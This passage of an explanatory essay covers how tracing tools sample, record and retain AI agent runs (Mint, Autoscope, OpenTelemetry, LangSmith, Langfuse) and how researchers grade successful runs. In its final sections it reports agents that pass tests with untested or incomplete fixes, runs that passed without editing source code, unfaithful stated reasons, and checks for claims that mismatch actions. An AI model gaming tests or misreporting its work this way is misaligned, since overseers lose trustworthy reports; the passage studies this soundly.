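Weighting corrects the counts but doesn't recover the 94,050 successful runs that the sampler dropped. A run with a weight of 20 also represents 19 dropped runs in the count, though those runs may have taken different routes. The five remaining runs with double charges have a combined weight of 100, close to the true number of 99, but the engineer still has only five to read. The estimate is also unstable, because the sampler could easily have kept three or eight such runs by chance, giving totals of 60 or 160.

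Weighting can't correct for runs that had no chance of being kept. Ertl excludes sampling rates of zero from his method because nobody can make an unbiased estimate of something the sampler never keeps. OpenTelemetry likewise doesn't count "never" as probability sampling. If the shop kept only errors, all its successes would have a sampling rate of zero, and no weighting of the failures could recover them.

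Some successful traces can have no chance of being kept, even when the team has a random policy. The tail sampler has an optional size limit, and it discards any trace above the limit before applying the policies. This protects the collector's memory, but if the shop stored the model's text in its traces, the largest ones could well come from its longest and most complicated successful runs. An overloaded collector also drops traces from memory before applying the policies to them. These traces had some chance of being kept, but nobody knows how much. When the probability is unknown, OpenTelemetry's specification requires a sampling stage to erase the threshold, because a wrong weight would be misleading.

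Hindsight, which Zhang and colleagues built, goes further in this direction. Each machine records every request in its own memory, and the system collects the record only if a program detects a symptom such as an error or a long delay. The researchers compare it to a car's dash-cam that saves the last hour of footage after a sudden jolt. Hindsight has much less overhead than tail sampling and misses fewer of the unusual failures it was designed to catch. But when a program avoids a problem early and no symptom appears, Hindsight doesn't collect the record.

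### Recovered trouble and avoided trouble

The worked example treated every run with an error as a failure. But Grafana's *Tail-based sampling* explains that an error policy checks the status of every span in a trace and keeps the whole trace if any span has an error. The policy doesn't check whether the run succeeded, so it can also keep successful runs in which something went wrong along the way.

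Suppose the payment service times out when the agent issues a refund, and a second attempt succeeds. Yandex Cloud's documentation page *Retries* recommends giving each attempt its own span, with the status "Error" for failed attempts and "Ok" for the successful one. With spans recorded this way, the sampler would keep the run's full trace, including the recovery. Someone studying how the agent handles faults would find every such run in the archive.

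This depends on where the developer records the error. OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors* reasonably advises against marking an operation as an error if the program retried or handled the problem and the operation then completed. But if the failed attempt has no span of its own, the trace contains no error and the sampler treats the run like any other success.

The mistyped order number in the kettle run may or may not count as an error. The order service might report an unknown number with the status code 404 ("not found"). According to the same page, a 404 is an error if the program expected the order to exist, but not if it was only checking whether the order existed. The sampler might therefore keep every run with a mistyped number or only 5% of them, depending on how a developer classified the 404.

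In the kettle run, the agent also checked the delivery date and so avoided wrongly refusing the refund. Nothing failed, so the trace records the check as a successful shipping lookup, which an error policy gives no reason to keep.

The difference can distort what people learn from the archive. Suppose the agent recovered in 400 of the 1,000 runs that contained an error, and avoided a mistake in 400 runs that contained none. The archive would hold all 400 recoveries but only about 20 of the avoided mistakes. A reader would probably conclude that the agent is reliable because it retries, although careful checking saved just as many refunds. Weighting would correct the totals only if the reader recognised the 20 avoided mistakes, and to do that she would have to work out what the agent would have done without the delivery date.

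Failures that aren't marked as errors are as hard to find as successes. If the agent refunds the wrong order but every service works correctly, the sampler has a 95% chance of discarding the run.

A team could write a policy for some of these cases. The tail sampler can select traces by almost any attribute, and one example in its manual keeps every trace in which a developer has set an attribute called "app.force_sample". The shop could set this attribute whenever the purchase date and the delivery date lead to different decisions, which would keep every run in which the agent avoided that mistake by looking up the delivery date. The shop would still depend on its 5% random sample for kinds of avoided trouble that nobody has thought of yet.

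## Alibaba's attempt to record every request

A team can't write a sampling policy to keep traces it doesn't yet know it will want. Engineers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, measured how often they had this problem, then built a system called Mint that keeps at least an outline of every request.

### Queries that found nothing

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mint*, studied traces from Alibaba systems that run on more than a million machines. One e-commerce system produced between 18.6 and 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day (about 21 to 23 million gigabytes) in February and March 2024. The five services with the most trace data averaged 7,639 gigabytes a day, which would have cost about $115,000 a month to store in full.

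Alibaba therefore discarded most of this data, using both head and tail sampling. Over 30 days, an average of 27.17% of analysts' trace queries found nothing because sampling had discarded the trace. In one case, analysts on 25 March needed particular requests from 21 March, and nobody could have known four days earlier which ones to keep.

The 27.17% covers every kind of discarded trace, which must include some failures that head sampling dropped. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites the figure as evidence that engineers often can't find normal (fault-free) traces. The paper also presents this average as a maximum.

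The figure also counts only the traces that somebody looked for. Analysts who query traces are probably troubleshooting most of the time, and few would search for a refund that nobody had complained about. The figure is still good evidence that people regularly want records that sampling rules did not select.

### How Mint splits a trace

Requests of the same type tend to take the same route and differ only in their details. Mint splits each trace into a pattern, which many traces share, and parameters, which vary. It keeps the pattern for every request and the parameters only for sampled ones. If the shop used Mint for its refund agent, the process would go like this:

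1. **Text.** Mint compares text values word by word. Suppose one run records "search orders by e-mail address ana@example.com" and another records the same phrase with a different address. Five of the six words match in order, so the similarity is 5/6, or 0.83. Mint groups texts whose similarity is above 0.8, so both become "search orders by e-mail address <*>".
2. **Numbers.** Mint replaces each number with a range. At the default setting each range ends at three times its starting point, so the ranges run from 1 to 3, 3 to 9, 9 to 27, 27 to 81 and so on.
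3. **Route.** Mint encodes the order and nesting of the spans and looks for an exact match in its library of patterns. If it finds none, it adds a new pattern.
4. **Identity.** Mint adds the trace's identifier to a Bloom filter attached to the pattern. A Bloom filter is a very compact list that sometimes reports an identifier it doesn't contain but never misses one it does.
5. **Sampling.** The parameters wait briefly in memory on the machine that produced them. Mint sends them to storage if the trace contains an unusually high number or a word from a list of suspicious words. It is also more likely to keep the parameters of traces that took a rare route.

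Mint saves space because requests take few distinct paths through ordinary software. In one hour, five Alibaba Cloud services produced 538,482 traces, which Mint reduced to 27 patterns.

Huang and colleagues measured Mint's storage and network use on two open-source test applications, where they marked 5% of requests as abnormal and kept those in full. Mint used 2.7% as much storage and 4.2% as much network traffic as full tracing. Tail sampling saved a similar amount of storage but almost no network traffic. In a separate test on one of Alibaba's production systems, Mint increased outgoing traffic by 2.88%, compared with 19.35% for head sampling at the same 10% rate.

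The researchers also replayed 14 days of real queries from three Alibaba subsystems, and Mint returned at least an approximate trace for every one. Analysts studying many requests at once could previously retrieve 3,000 to 5,000 spans per query, which might cover only a few minutes. With the approximate traces, they could retrieve millions.

### What an unsampled success still lacks

Suppose the shop records the details of the kettle run as attributes, and Mint doesn't select the run for sampling.

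| Step | Full record | What Mint keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order number that the customer typed | 77310 | 59,049 to 177,147 |
| Search by e-mail address | ana@example.com | <*> |
| Select an order | 77130 | 59,049 to 177,147 |
| Read the purchase date | 34 days ago | 27 to 81 days ago |
| Read the delivery date | 27 days ago | 9 to 27 days ago |
| Issue the refund | $42 | $27 to $81 |

Mint keeps the sequence of steps, which is much more than the three-line INFO log kept. By counting traces per pattern, the shop could have noticed the rise in e-mail searches in April. Mint's bias toward rare routes could also help record the agent's rare good practices, such as refunding both payments after a double charge.

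The approximate trace omits the details that explain why the agent took those steps. The customer had swapped two digits of her order number, but a reader couldn't discover this because both numbers fall in the same range. The two dates remain distinguishable only by luck. If the kettle had arrived 28 days ago, both dates would read "27 to 81 days ago", and the trace would no longer show that checking the delivery date had saved the refund. The trace also omits that the agent chose one of the customer's two orders because it contained a kettle.

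### Autoscope keeps part of every trace

Wu and colleagues take another approach, which they call span-level sampling. Their system, Autoscope, keeps some spans of every trace and works out the rest from the program's source code.

Autoscope analyses a program's code to find groups of steps that always occur together, and keeps at least one span (the record of a single step) from each group. Within a group it prefers spans that took unusually long. Suppose an ordinary refund program always reads the order, then the return policy, then the shipping record. Anyone who knows the code can infer all three steps from the span for one. If the program sometimes branches to an e-mail search, Autoscope has to keep a separate span for the search, because the other steps don't show whether it happened.

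To show why this is needed, Wu and colleagues estimate how much other samplers keep:

| Sampler | Normal traces kept | Abnormal traces kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 5% | 1–20% | under 1% |
| Perch, Sifter and TraceMesh | under 1% | over 80% |
| TraStrainer | 1–20% | over 80% |
| Autoscope | over 80% | over 80% |

These estimates are rough. A random 5% sample should keep about 5% of abnormal traces too, and the paper's text gives the figure as 1–20%, so "under 1%" looks like a mistake. The number of normal traces a sampler keeps also depends on how much data it may keep in total. In the paper's experiments, only about 4% of traces involved a fault, and every sampler could keep at least 15% of the data. Unless the faulty traces were much longer than the others, most of what each sampler kept must have been normal. The table is more plausible for a sampler that may keep very little data. Autoscope's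 "over 80%" also counts traces of which it keeps only a few spans.

Wu and colleagues tested Autoscope on 45,676 traces from two open-source applications. They report that it shrank the traces by 81.2%, though it kept an average of 19.8% of spans, which would be a reduction of 80.2%. It retained 98.1% of the faulty spans, compared with 92.3% for TraceMesh, the best of the samplers that keep or drop whole traces. They then gave the sampled traces to four root-cause analysis tools, which try to name the component responsible for a fault. A score for how highly these tools ranked the true cause improved by 8.3% on average.

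Autoscope preserves exact details in the spans it keeps, which Mint doesn't do for unsampled traces. But when it reconstructs a trace for analysis, it fills in missing durations from historical averages. It is also more likely to keep slow spans, so if one step of a successful run was unusually quick, the reconstruction would probably show it taking the usual time. That would hide the step's speed from someone looking for better ways of working.

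### Normal traces as comparison material

Both teams keep normal traces mainly because they help explain abnormal ones. Huang and colleagues injected 56 faults into their test applications and gave three root-cause tools the traces each sampler had kept, holding the amount of data equal. The tools' first guess was right about 50% of the time with Mint's traces, compared with about 25% with the others. The tools compare faulty requests with common ones, and the other samplers had discarded too many common ones.

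This is a reasonable test of a debugging tool, but a record can pass it while omitting most of what happened in successful runs. Wu and colleagues cite a study of Alibaba's traces in which 90% of spans contributed little information and 10% were critical for diagnosing performance problems. Someone studying how the work normally gets done might choose different spans.

Keeping every trace can make diagnosis less accurate. In *Gleaner*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a sampler that favours anomalies and variety while keeping some healthy traces for each entry point to the system. With a 1% sample, one root-cause tool's first answer was right 56% of the time, compared with 41% when it had all the traces. A second tool improved from 11% to 19%, and a third stayed at 45%. These results are evidence against storing every trace to find faults, but none of the three teams tested whether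 1% is enough to learn how successful work varies.

Some uses of normal traces don't depend on a fault. Alibaba's analysts could run their larger queries on any group of requests. In *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast*, Anand, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that can compare two populations of traces, such as those from before and after a software update. The shop could use it to compare successful refunds in March and April. But Anand and colleagues present the tool as an aid to diagnosis and evaluate it by comparing anomalous traces with normal ones.

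### Whether patterns would fit agent runs

Mint works when many requests share a pattern, and there is some evidence that agent runs do. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times on each of six models. The sequences of tools in repeated runs had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tools' arguments were less similar, at 0.69, and the final replies matched exactly less than 5% of the time. This resembles Mint's division into a stable pattern and varying parameters.

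But these tasks were short, typically with two or three tool calls, and the study used simulated tools and ran on models that are now old. It also repeated identical tasks, whereas a real shop's customers all have slightly different problems.

Mint requires an exact match between routes, so one extra search would create a new pattern. Longer runs are therefore much less likely to match. If each step had a 95% chance of following the usual route, a run of 3 steps would follow the whole route 86% of the time (0.95³), but a run of 40 steps would do so only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). Runs of that length are common in programming. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) reports averages of between 13 and 54 actions per task for the leading models it examined in detail.

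Even in ordinary software, the number of patterns also grows when each pattern includes more detail. Yang and colleagues' main dataset contains 1,474,537 traces that follow 517 distinct paths through the services. When the researchers also counted log messages, errors and slowness as part of the pattern, the number of patterns rose to 285,059, or about one for every five traces. Faults that the researchers injected probably account for some of this variety.

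The model's text would be even harder to fit into shared patterns. If two 96-word replies to customers shared 40 words in the same order, their similarity would be 0.42, far below Mint's threshold. Mint would give each reply its own pattern, and the library would grow with almost every run. Leaving the text out would keep the library small but lose the agent's stated reasons.

Mint would mask numbers and identifiers that a reader needs to follow an agent's decisions. The agent needs many of the same values to act. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tool results make up the largest share of what an agent accumulates during a run. Much of this text can be heavily compressed, but it also contains paths and identifiers that later actions need exactly, and changing one character can make an action fail.

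Autoscope would probably save little on agents. It relies on source code that fixes which steps occur together, but an agent's code typically runs a loop that calls the model for the next step and then runs the tool the model selects. Nothing in that code implies that a shipping lookup will follow a policy lookup, so Autoscope could infer few steps.

Broader patterns might work better. *GraphACM* (2026) merges equivalent points in repeated runs and compares what the agent did at each, so an extra action doesn't make the whole run count as different. Badertdinov and Golubev sort coding agents' commands into ten categories, such as searching, reading and editing. They compared 60 pairs of agents that solved almost the same share of tasks, and in 58 pairs the agents differed on at least three of six measures of how they worked, such as the number of actions or how often they ran tests. When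 they compared an agent with itself, this happened less than 1% of the time. A count of actions by category would take up very little space and preserve differences that a success rate hides, though it wouldn't explain any single run.

Each agent run also contains a lot of repetition, which a team can remove without losing any detail. *TraceLite* (2026) finds considerable overlap between the tool results at different steps of programming tasks. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) found that LangGraph, a popular agent framework, stored the average piece of content about 13 times. They stored each distinct piece once and pointed to it wherever it recurred, which made the records of seven frameworks between 4.8 and 32.7 times smaller. The smaller records still allowed an exact reconstruction of the agent's history wherever the original records had.

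This would probably be enough for many teams. Yu and colleagues also describe a company whose agents generated about 56 megabytes of data per run on average, far more than the refund agent would need. At that rate, the shop's 200,000 runs a month would take up about 11 terabytes before compression. Alibaba's five busiest services produced that much trace data in about a day and a half.

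## What tracing tools keep from a successful AI agent run

A small shop is unlikely to build its own recording system the way Alibaba did. It would probably install a ready-made tracing tool, and the tool's default settings would determine most of what it kept about a successful refund. Some of those settings, and much of the advice about them, come from tracing web requests.

### Why the rules for web requests fit badly

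Sentry sells error-monitoring and tracing tools. Its article *Sample AI traces at 100% without sampling everything* describes a website built by a Sentry developer, where an agent suggested ways to speed up web pages. The developer kept 10% of production traces, as Sentry's setup recommended. When a tool call went wrong, important spans were missing.

The cause was head sampling. Sentry's software makes one sampling decision, for the root span, and every span beneath it inherits that decision. In a web application, the root span is usually the incoming web request, and the agent starts somewhere inside it, so the sampling rate a team picked for ordinary web traffic also applies to its agents. The software keeps or drops all 11 spans in the post's example run together, including four model calls and four tool calls.

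Discarding the traces of most web requests usually does little harm, because the next request for the same page is nearly identical. Agent runs vary more. *Agent Trace Sampling*, a blog post on tianpan.co, compares a successful run that made eleven tool calls and revised its plan three times with one that made two calls and no revisions. Both pass the same test, but the longer run may be an early sign of trouble, since a later prompt change could make the agent revise its plan far more often.

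According to the post, a 1% sample of successes was as good as the full set for web requests, but isn't for agents. This overstates the problem, since a large enough random sample can still show how often agents take each route. But the sample doesn't include the details of the dropped runs, which matter more when agents take different routes.

Agents' failures are also harder to detect. AI Engineer's *Observability* points out that an agent can receive a success code for every request and still take the wrong action. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) add in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the sequence of steps, and that one request can have several acceptable responses. Two good replies to the kettle customer might share few words, so a sampler can't find bad runs by comparing each reply with an expected one.

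### What the standard fields record

OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for tracing generative AI. They fix the names of common fields so that different companies' tools can read the same data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for the whole agent run, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for each model call and each tool call. The conventions rank fields by how strongly they ask developers to fill them in:

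| Level | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Required | The type of operation; for model calls and agent runs, the company providing the model |
| Required under a condition | The model requested, the agent's name and version, and a conversation identifier, if available; the type of error, if the operation ended in one |
| Recommended | The tool's name, the model that answered, the number of tokens (pieces of text) read and written, and the reason the model stopped writing |
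| Only on request | The instructions, messages and outputs; the tools on offer; each tool call's arguments and result |

With only the first three rows filled in, a reader could see that the refund agent called one tool after another, how long each call took and which model it used. The trace would not contain the customer's message, the orders the agent found or its reply.

OpenTelemetry advises against capturing prompts and completions by default because they are often large and sensitive, but it asks developers of tracing software to let users turn capture on. In an example from Greptime (2026), a database company, one line of Python adds tracing to an application that calls OpenAI's models, but the developer must turn on the capture of prompts and completions separately.

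This default removes the content of failed and successful runs alike. A failed operation gains one field, the type of error, which holds a category such as "timeout". Successful tool calls have one advantage, an optional field for the tool's result that applies only if the call succeeded. Still, missing content probably does more harm to the study of successes, because no standard field gives a clue to what went right, as the error type does for what went wrong. The closest is the reason the model stopped writing, which would probably be the same whether the agent had refunded the right order or the wrong one.

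A team that wants to keep content can record it directly on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this best when volumes are manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or the storage complies with them, such as in testing before release. For production systems with large or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span.

Separate storage could help people who study successes. Under the conventions, tracing software that supports such uploads should run the upload code whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The shop could therefore keep the text of a run whose trace it had dropped. The reference to that text would be lost with the span, so the upload code would also have to save the trace's identifier with the text.

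OpenTelemetry's conventions still have the status "Development", so the fields may change. The conventions are now in a separate repository, according to *Moved*, a notice at their old address.

### How long the tools keep a run

LangSmith is a tracing service from the company LangChain, and Langfuse is an open-source alternative that also has a hosted version. Both can store an agent's inputs, outputs and steps. LangChain's *Data retention* and Langfuse's *Data Retention* set quite different rules for deleting this data.

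| Tool | Structure kept | Content kept | For how long | What triggers more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Spans for the agent run, model calls and tool calls | None by default | Depends on the team's storage | A switch for content, or code that uploads it |
| Sentry | The whole tree of spans, or nothing | Prompts and responses, if the trace is kept | Varies by plan (for errors, 30 or 90 days) | A higher sampling rate for agents |
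| LangSmith | Up to 25,000 steps per trace | Inputs and outputs | 14 days, or up to 180 if extended | A rule match, an automatic evaluation, or feedback with a special flag |
| Langfuse | Traces and their steps | Inputs, outputs, scores and media files | Until the team sets a limit; the hosted plans show the last 30 days, 90 days or 3 years | Nothing extends a single trace; the team can export data or copy examples to a dataset |

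LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?*, from March 2026, gives the 14-day figure and states that deletion is permanent. Extended retention was then 400 days. LangChain has since capped retention on its hosted service at 180 days for traces recorded from 14 September 2026.

LangSmith keeps a trace longer if an automation rule matches it or an online evaluator (a program that scores traces as they arrive) scores it. This is the default for new rules and evaluators, but teams can turn it off. LangChain explains that it considers these traces "fundamentally more interesting" than others and wants to charge much less for traces nobody uses.

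This mechanism doesn't depend on errors, so a rule could match refunds that involved the e-mail search as easily as complaints. An older LangChain tutorial sets up a rule that keeps a random 10% of all traces for longer. This gives a baseline sample, in which every run has a known probability of being chosen, whatever its outcome. But a team whose only rules look for errors would have only traces with errors left after two weeks.

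LangChain's *Why are my traces being automatically upgraded to extended retention?* describes an earlier rule under which LangSmith kept a trace longer if it received any feedback or was added to an annotation queue, a list of traces for people to review. Now a note in LangSmith's interface or a place in the queue has no effect, and feedback from a program extends retention only if the program is set to do so. If a support worker marked the kettle run as a good example and queued it for next month's review, the trace would expire before the review. Under the old rule, it would have lasted 400 days.

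The support worker could save the example in a dataset, a collection of inputs and outputs for testing. LangSmith keeps datasets indefinitely, and Langfuse exempts them from its deletion rules. But a saved item in Langfuse contains the selected input, the expected output and some metadata, and its link to the original trace stops working once the trace expires. The shop would then have the customer's message and the agent's reply, but not the steps the agent took between them.

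Datadog, another large monitoring company, keeps production traces from AI applications for 15 days by default and 90 at most, according to its *Data Retention Periods*. Customers can keep traces of experiments for up to 365 days, about four times the maximum for production traces.

Datadog's product for ordinary applications keeps indexed spans for 15 or 30 days, but keeps "viewed traces" for as long as the customer has an account. If people open traces mostly when something has gone wrong, which seems likely, most of the traces kept this long will show problems, even though the retention rule doesn't mention errors.

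Short retention periods are especially a problem for long agent sessions. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027) reports that in a month of data from a production system, most agent sessions were short but some lasted for weeks, with gaps of hours or days between requests. If a tool stored one of these long sessions as several traces, a 14-day limit could delete the earliest traces before the agent had finished.

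Deletion also has good reasons behind it. LangChain cites cost and privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR, which require organisations to delete personal data that they no longer need. The kettle run contains a customer's e-mail address and details of what she bought. (The company that provides the model may hold its own copy under separate rules.)

### Keep the errors, or keep everything

tianpan.co recommends a version of the policy that SigNoz and Arize also describe. A team keeps every trace with a failure and 1–10% of the "boring" successes. It also keeps the traces that used the most tokens, such as the top 5%, because a high cost can reveal an agent stuck in a loop.

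The post opens with a team that traced everything. Its tracing bill rose from $12,000 in November to $81,000 in March, and the trace of an important failure was still buried under 20 million successful spans "nobody needed". The post doesn't name the team or give a source for these figures, so they are best read as an illustration.

The rule about cost would help someone studying successes because it keeps long, expensive runs that ended well, but it would miss a cheap run in which the agent found a better approach. The post also recommends keeping runs that took an unusual path, but none of its three rules selects for them directly.

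Its suggested setup also conflicts with its first rule. To save network traffic, it has the application discard about half of all traces at random before they reach the tail sampler. A tail sampler set to keep every error would then keep only about half of them, since no later stage can recover a discarded trace.

By contrast, Sentry's *Sampling Strategies* advises keeping all agent runs and sampling only the other traffic, at 20% in its examples. The main argument is cost. Sentry's post on the subject estimates that a typical agent run costs $0.02 to $0.15 in model calls and a fraction of a cent to trace. At those prices, the shop would pay $4,000 to $30,000 a month for the model calls in its 200,000 runs and less than $2,000 to trace them all.

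This is hard to reconcile with the experience of tianpan.co's team, which came to spend more on tracing than on model calls. The size of the runs may explain part of the difference, since Sentry's estimate assumes about nine spans per run, while tianpan.co describes a typical agent trace as having 200. Sentry's figures also use prices for models that are now old. The refund agent is much closer to Sentry's example, so the shop could probably afford to keep everything.

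Both sides argue mostly from failures. Sentry warns that a 10% sampling rate hides 90% of agent failures. In its example, an agent hallucinates on run 67 and works perfectly on run 420. Sentry warns about losing run 67 and mentions run 420 only to show that the fault might not happen again.

The vendors also have a financial interest in what they recommend. Sentry earns more when customers send more data, and LangChain charges more for traces that customers keep longer. This doesn't make their advice wrong, and a team that keeps every run to catch hallucinations also keeps every success. But if the team later needs to cut its bill, it will probably drop the successes first, because it kept them only as a by-product.

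Some other uses require successful runs. Zheng and Yang describe researchers who train models on successful runs, and others who compare successful and failed sessions on similar tasks to draw lessons for future ones. AI Engineer advises investigators to compare a failed run with a similar successful one and look for the first important difference. It also suggests keeping a random sample of traces for estimating rates and a separate set with extra errors for diagnosis if one policy can't serve both purposes.

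For teams that can't trace every run, Sentry suggests writing a log message after every model call. Sentry's example message contains the model's name, the token counts, the duration and the word "success". The kettle run might produce eight such messages, and none would show that the agent had searched by e-mail address.

### The kettle run under two configurations

Suppose the shop chooses between two ways of recording its refund agent's runs. The lean configuration uses OpenTelemetry's default fields and keeps every trace with an error and 5% of the others. The full configuration also captures content, keeps every run and stores the data on Langfuse's Pro plan with no deletion policy.

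If the lean sampler happened to keep the kettle run, its record of the e-mail search might look like this:

```
operation    execute_tool
tool name    search_orders_by_email
tool type    function
duration     0.3 s
```

The full configuration would add two fields:

```
arguments    ana@example.com
result       order 77130, kettle, purchased 34 days ago
             order 76952, toaster, purchased 80 days ago
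```

The two records would answer different questions later:

| Question | Lean record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| How many refunds in April needed an e-mail search? | An estimate from the sample | An exact count |
| Did the agent look up the policy and the shipping record before paying? | Yes, from the order of the spans | Yes |
| Why did the first lookup find nothing? | No answer | The customer swapped two digits |
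| Was the refund within the 30 days? | No answer | Yes, by the delivery date |
| Why did the agent choose order 77130? | No answer | Both orders, and any reason the model wrote down |
| What did the agent tell the customer? | No answer | The full reply |
| Did the money reach her card? | No answer | Only the payment service's response |
| Was she satisfied? | No answer | No answer, unless she left feedback |
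| What happened in her run, if she asks two months later? | A 5% chance that the trace exists | The whole run |

The lean record is more informative than its size suggests, but only because the e-mail search is a separate tool. If the developer had written one tool, "find_order", that accepted either an order number or an e-mail address, the default fields would show two calls to the same tool. The increase in e-mail searches in April would then look like an increase in repeated lookups. Giving each kind of action its own tool name takes almost no storage and reveals nothing about the customer.

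Even the full record may not show why the model made its choice. The model might have written that it chose order 77130 because the customer mentioned a kettle, but AI Engineer warns against treating such text as a faithful account of how the model reached its output. In experiments, models have explained their answers without mentioning inputs that influenced them. The shop could test the stated reason by removing "kettle" from the ticket, rerunning the task in a test environment, and checking whether the agent still chose the same order.

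A reader could use the full record to check whether a correct refund also followed the shop's policy, which the result alone doesn't show. Each check takes several minutes, and the shop has 200,000 runs a month.

The full record is also useful only while the tool retains it. Suppose the shop noticed at the end of April that e-mail searches had become common, and wanted to compare April's refunds with March's. It could open runs from both months on Langfuse, but on LangSmith's 14-day tier the last March traces would have expired on 14 April.

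## AI agents that pass the test by a poor process

Reading thousands of runs by hand would take too long, so researchers who study successful runs in bulk use programs or other AI models to read the records. These researchers find that runs labeled successful can differ greatly in how the agent worked.

### How AgentLens grades a coding run

Much of this research concerns coding agents, because their tasks come with automatic tests. An agent receives a bug report, changes the code, and succeeds if the changed program passes the tests. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,136 successful runs on 47 such tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real bug reports from open-source projects. All the runs used the same agent program, OpenHands, with one of eight models.

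The researchers' software, AgentLens, grades a run in three steps:

1. It labels each step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. The label depends on what came before, so opening a file counts as exploring at first, but as checking once the agent has edited that file.
2. It merges other successful runs on the same task, normally five, into a branching map of routes that worked.
3. It compares the run with this map and gives it a score out of 100.

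| Maximum points | What earns them |
|---|---|
| 25 | Covering the steps on the closest route in the map |
| 25 | Coherence, or moving forward through the work without going back or blindly repeating steps |
| 18 | Including each kind of step that the reference route includes |
| 12 | Going through the kinds of step in a similar order |
| 10 | Matching the individual steps of the reference in order |
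| 10 | Passing the tests |

AgentLens calculates coherence from the changes between one step and the next:

coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

Going from exploring to editing is a forward move, and going from checking back to exploring is a backward one. In one of the paper's examples, a disorderly run makes 12 moves, of which 6 go forward, 2 go back and 4 stay in the same phase. It also has 4 blind retries. Its coherence is about 6/8 × (1 − 4/12) = 0.5, so it earns half of the 25 points.

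Sahoo and colleagues call a successful run "Ideal" if it scores at least 70, "Solid" from 47 up to 70, and "Lucky" below 47. They classed 229 runs (20.2%) as Ideal, 785 (69.1%) as Solid and 122 (10.7%) as Lucky. The lower cutoff comes from a separate set of runs, where a score of about 46 on a related scale best separated successes from failures. A Lucky run is roughly one that passed although its process resembled that of a failed run. The upper cutoff is only a convention, so the share of Ideal runs means less.

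### Five passing runs on one task

One task, a fault in the Python library Requests, shows how wide the range can be. All five of these runs have the same success label:

| Model | Score | Steps | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 11 | Found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed the change |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67 | 28 | Solved the task after searching more widely than it needed to |
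| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 4 | Made a targeted edit and stopped without testing it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 32 | 6 | Wrote a script to reproduce the fault and stopped |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 34 | Read and searched files repeatedly |

In the last two rows, neither agent edited the library's source code, according to Sahoo and colleagues, yet both runs passed. Reproducing a fault doesn't repair it, so either the record is missing an edit or the tests could pass without one. In the second case, the runs would be failures mislabeled as passes. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky runs.

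AgentLens sorts the Lucky runs into five groups by fixed rules:

- **Brute force (42 runs).** The agent repeated similar attempts until one worked. These runs averaged 36 steps, of which AgentLens counted 20 as wasted.
- **Incomplete fix (41 runs).** The agent repaired part of the problem, and the tests didn't cover the rest.
- **No checking (19 runs).** The agent made a fix within eight steps and never tested it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of these.
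- **Different but valid (15 runs).** The agent solved the problem in a legitimate way that the reference runs didn't use.
- **Excessive exploration (5 runs).** The agent kept looking around without a clear purpose. In one run, GPT-4.1 passed the relevant tests at step 43, then carried on for 57 more steps. It used 2.6 million tokens on a one-line fix.

The untested and incomplete fixes are the most worrying for safety. They resemble the shortcuts that Hollnagel and colleagues describe, which give good results until conditions change. An untested fix costs less than a tested one and gets the same label, so a team that looked only at success rates and costs would prefer it.

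The share of successes that were Lucky also varied by model, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest success rate, at 77.3%, but 18.7% of its successes were Lucky. These models are now old, so the figures are less useful for choosing a model than for showing that success rates can hide such differences.

### Unusual routes that work

In AgentLens, 65 of the 100 points depend on resemblance to the reference runs. In principle, a perfectly coherent run that passed the tests but shared nothing with the references would score 35 and count as Lucky.

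About 53% of the successful runs fit a profile that Sahoo and colleagues call "efficient but atypical", meaning that the process was orderly but overlapped little with the reference routes. AgentLens generally rated these runs Solid despite the low overlap. Only about 18% of successful runs were both orderly and close to the references. This supports keeping many successful runs, since a few typical examples would not represent the rest.

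The score was probably unfair to the 15 different-but-valid runs. In one, an agent reproduced a fault in the documentation tool Sphinx, repaired it and tested the repair, but scored only 37 because its steps differed from those in the reference runs. Without these 15 runs, the Lucky share falls from 10.7% to 9.4%.

The Lucky share also depends on which successful runs are used to build the maps. When the researchers rebuilt the maps from different successful runs, the share was 8.3%. Lucky runs can become part of a map, and excluding them raised the share to 9.2%. "About one in ten" is therefore a fair summary of the group, but the label on any single run is less certain.

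Human judgement supports only part of the method. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps, and AgentLens matched their consensus 93.8% of the time, so it can usually tell exploring from checking. The paper doesn't report whether engineers who read the Lucky runs would agree that the work was poor. It also lists missing verification as a fault in 94.3% of Lucky runs, although its breakdown shows that 65 of the 122 included some checking. The 94.3% figure probably includes runs that checked less than the references did.

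### Correct bookings and broken rules

A customer-service agent can reach the right result while misinforming the customer or breaking a rule. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The benchmark mainly checks results, such as whether the booking database ends in the expected state. The researchers' method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, adds six requirements:

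- The agent's actions followed the company's policy.
- The agent described that policy correctly.
- The agent's claims about its actions matched what it did.
- The agent reported data from the company's systems correctly.
- The agent respected the customer's stated wishes.
- The agent answered the customer's questions.

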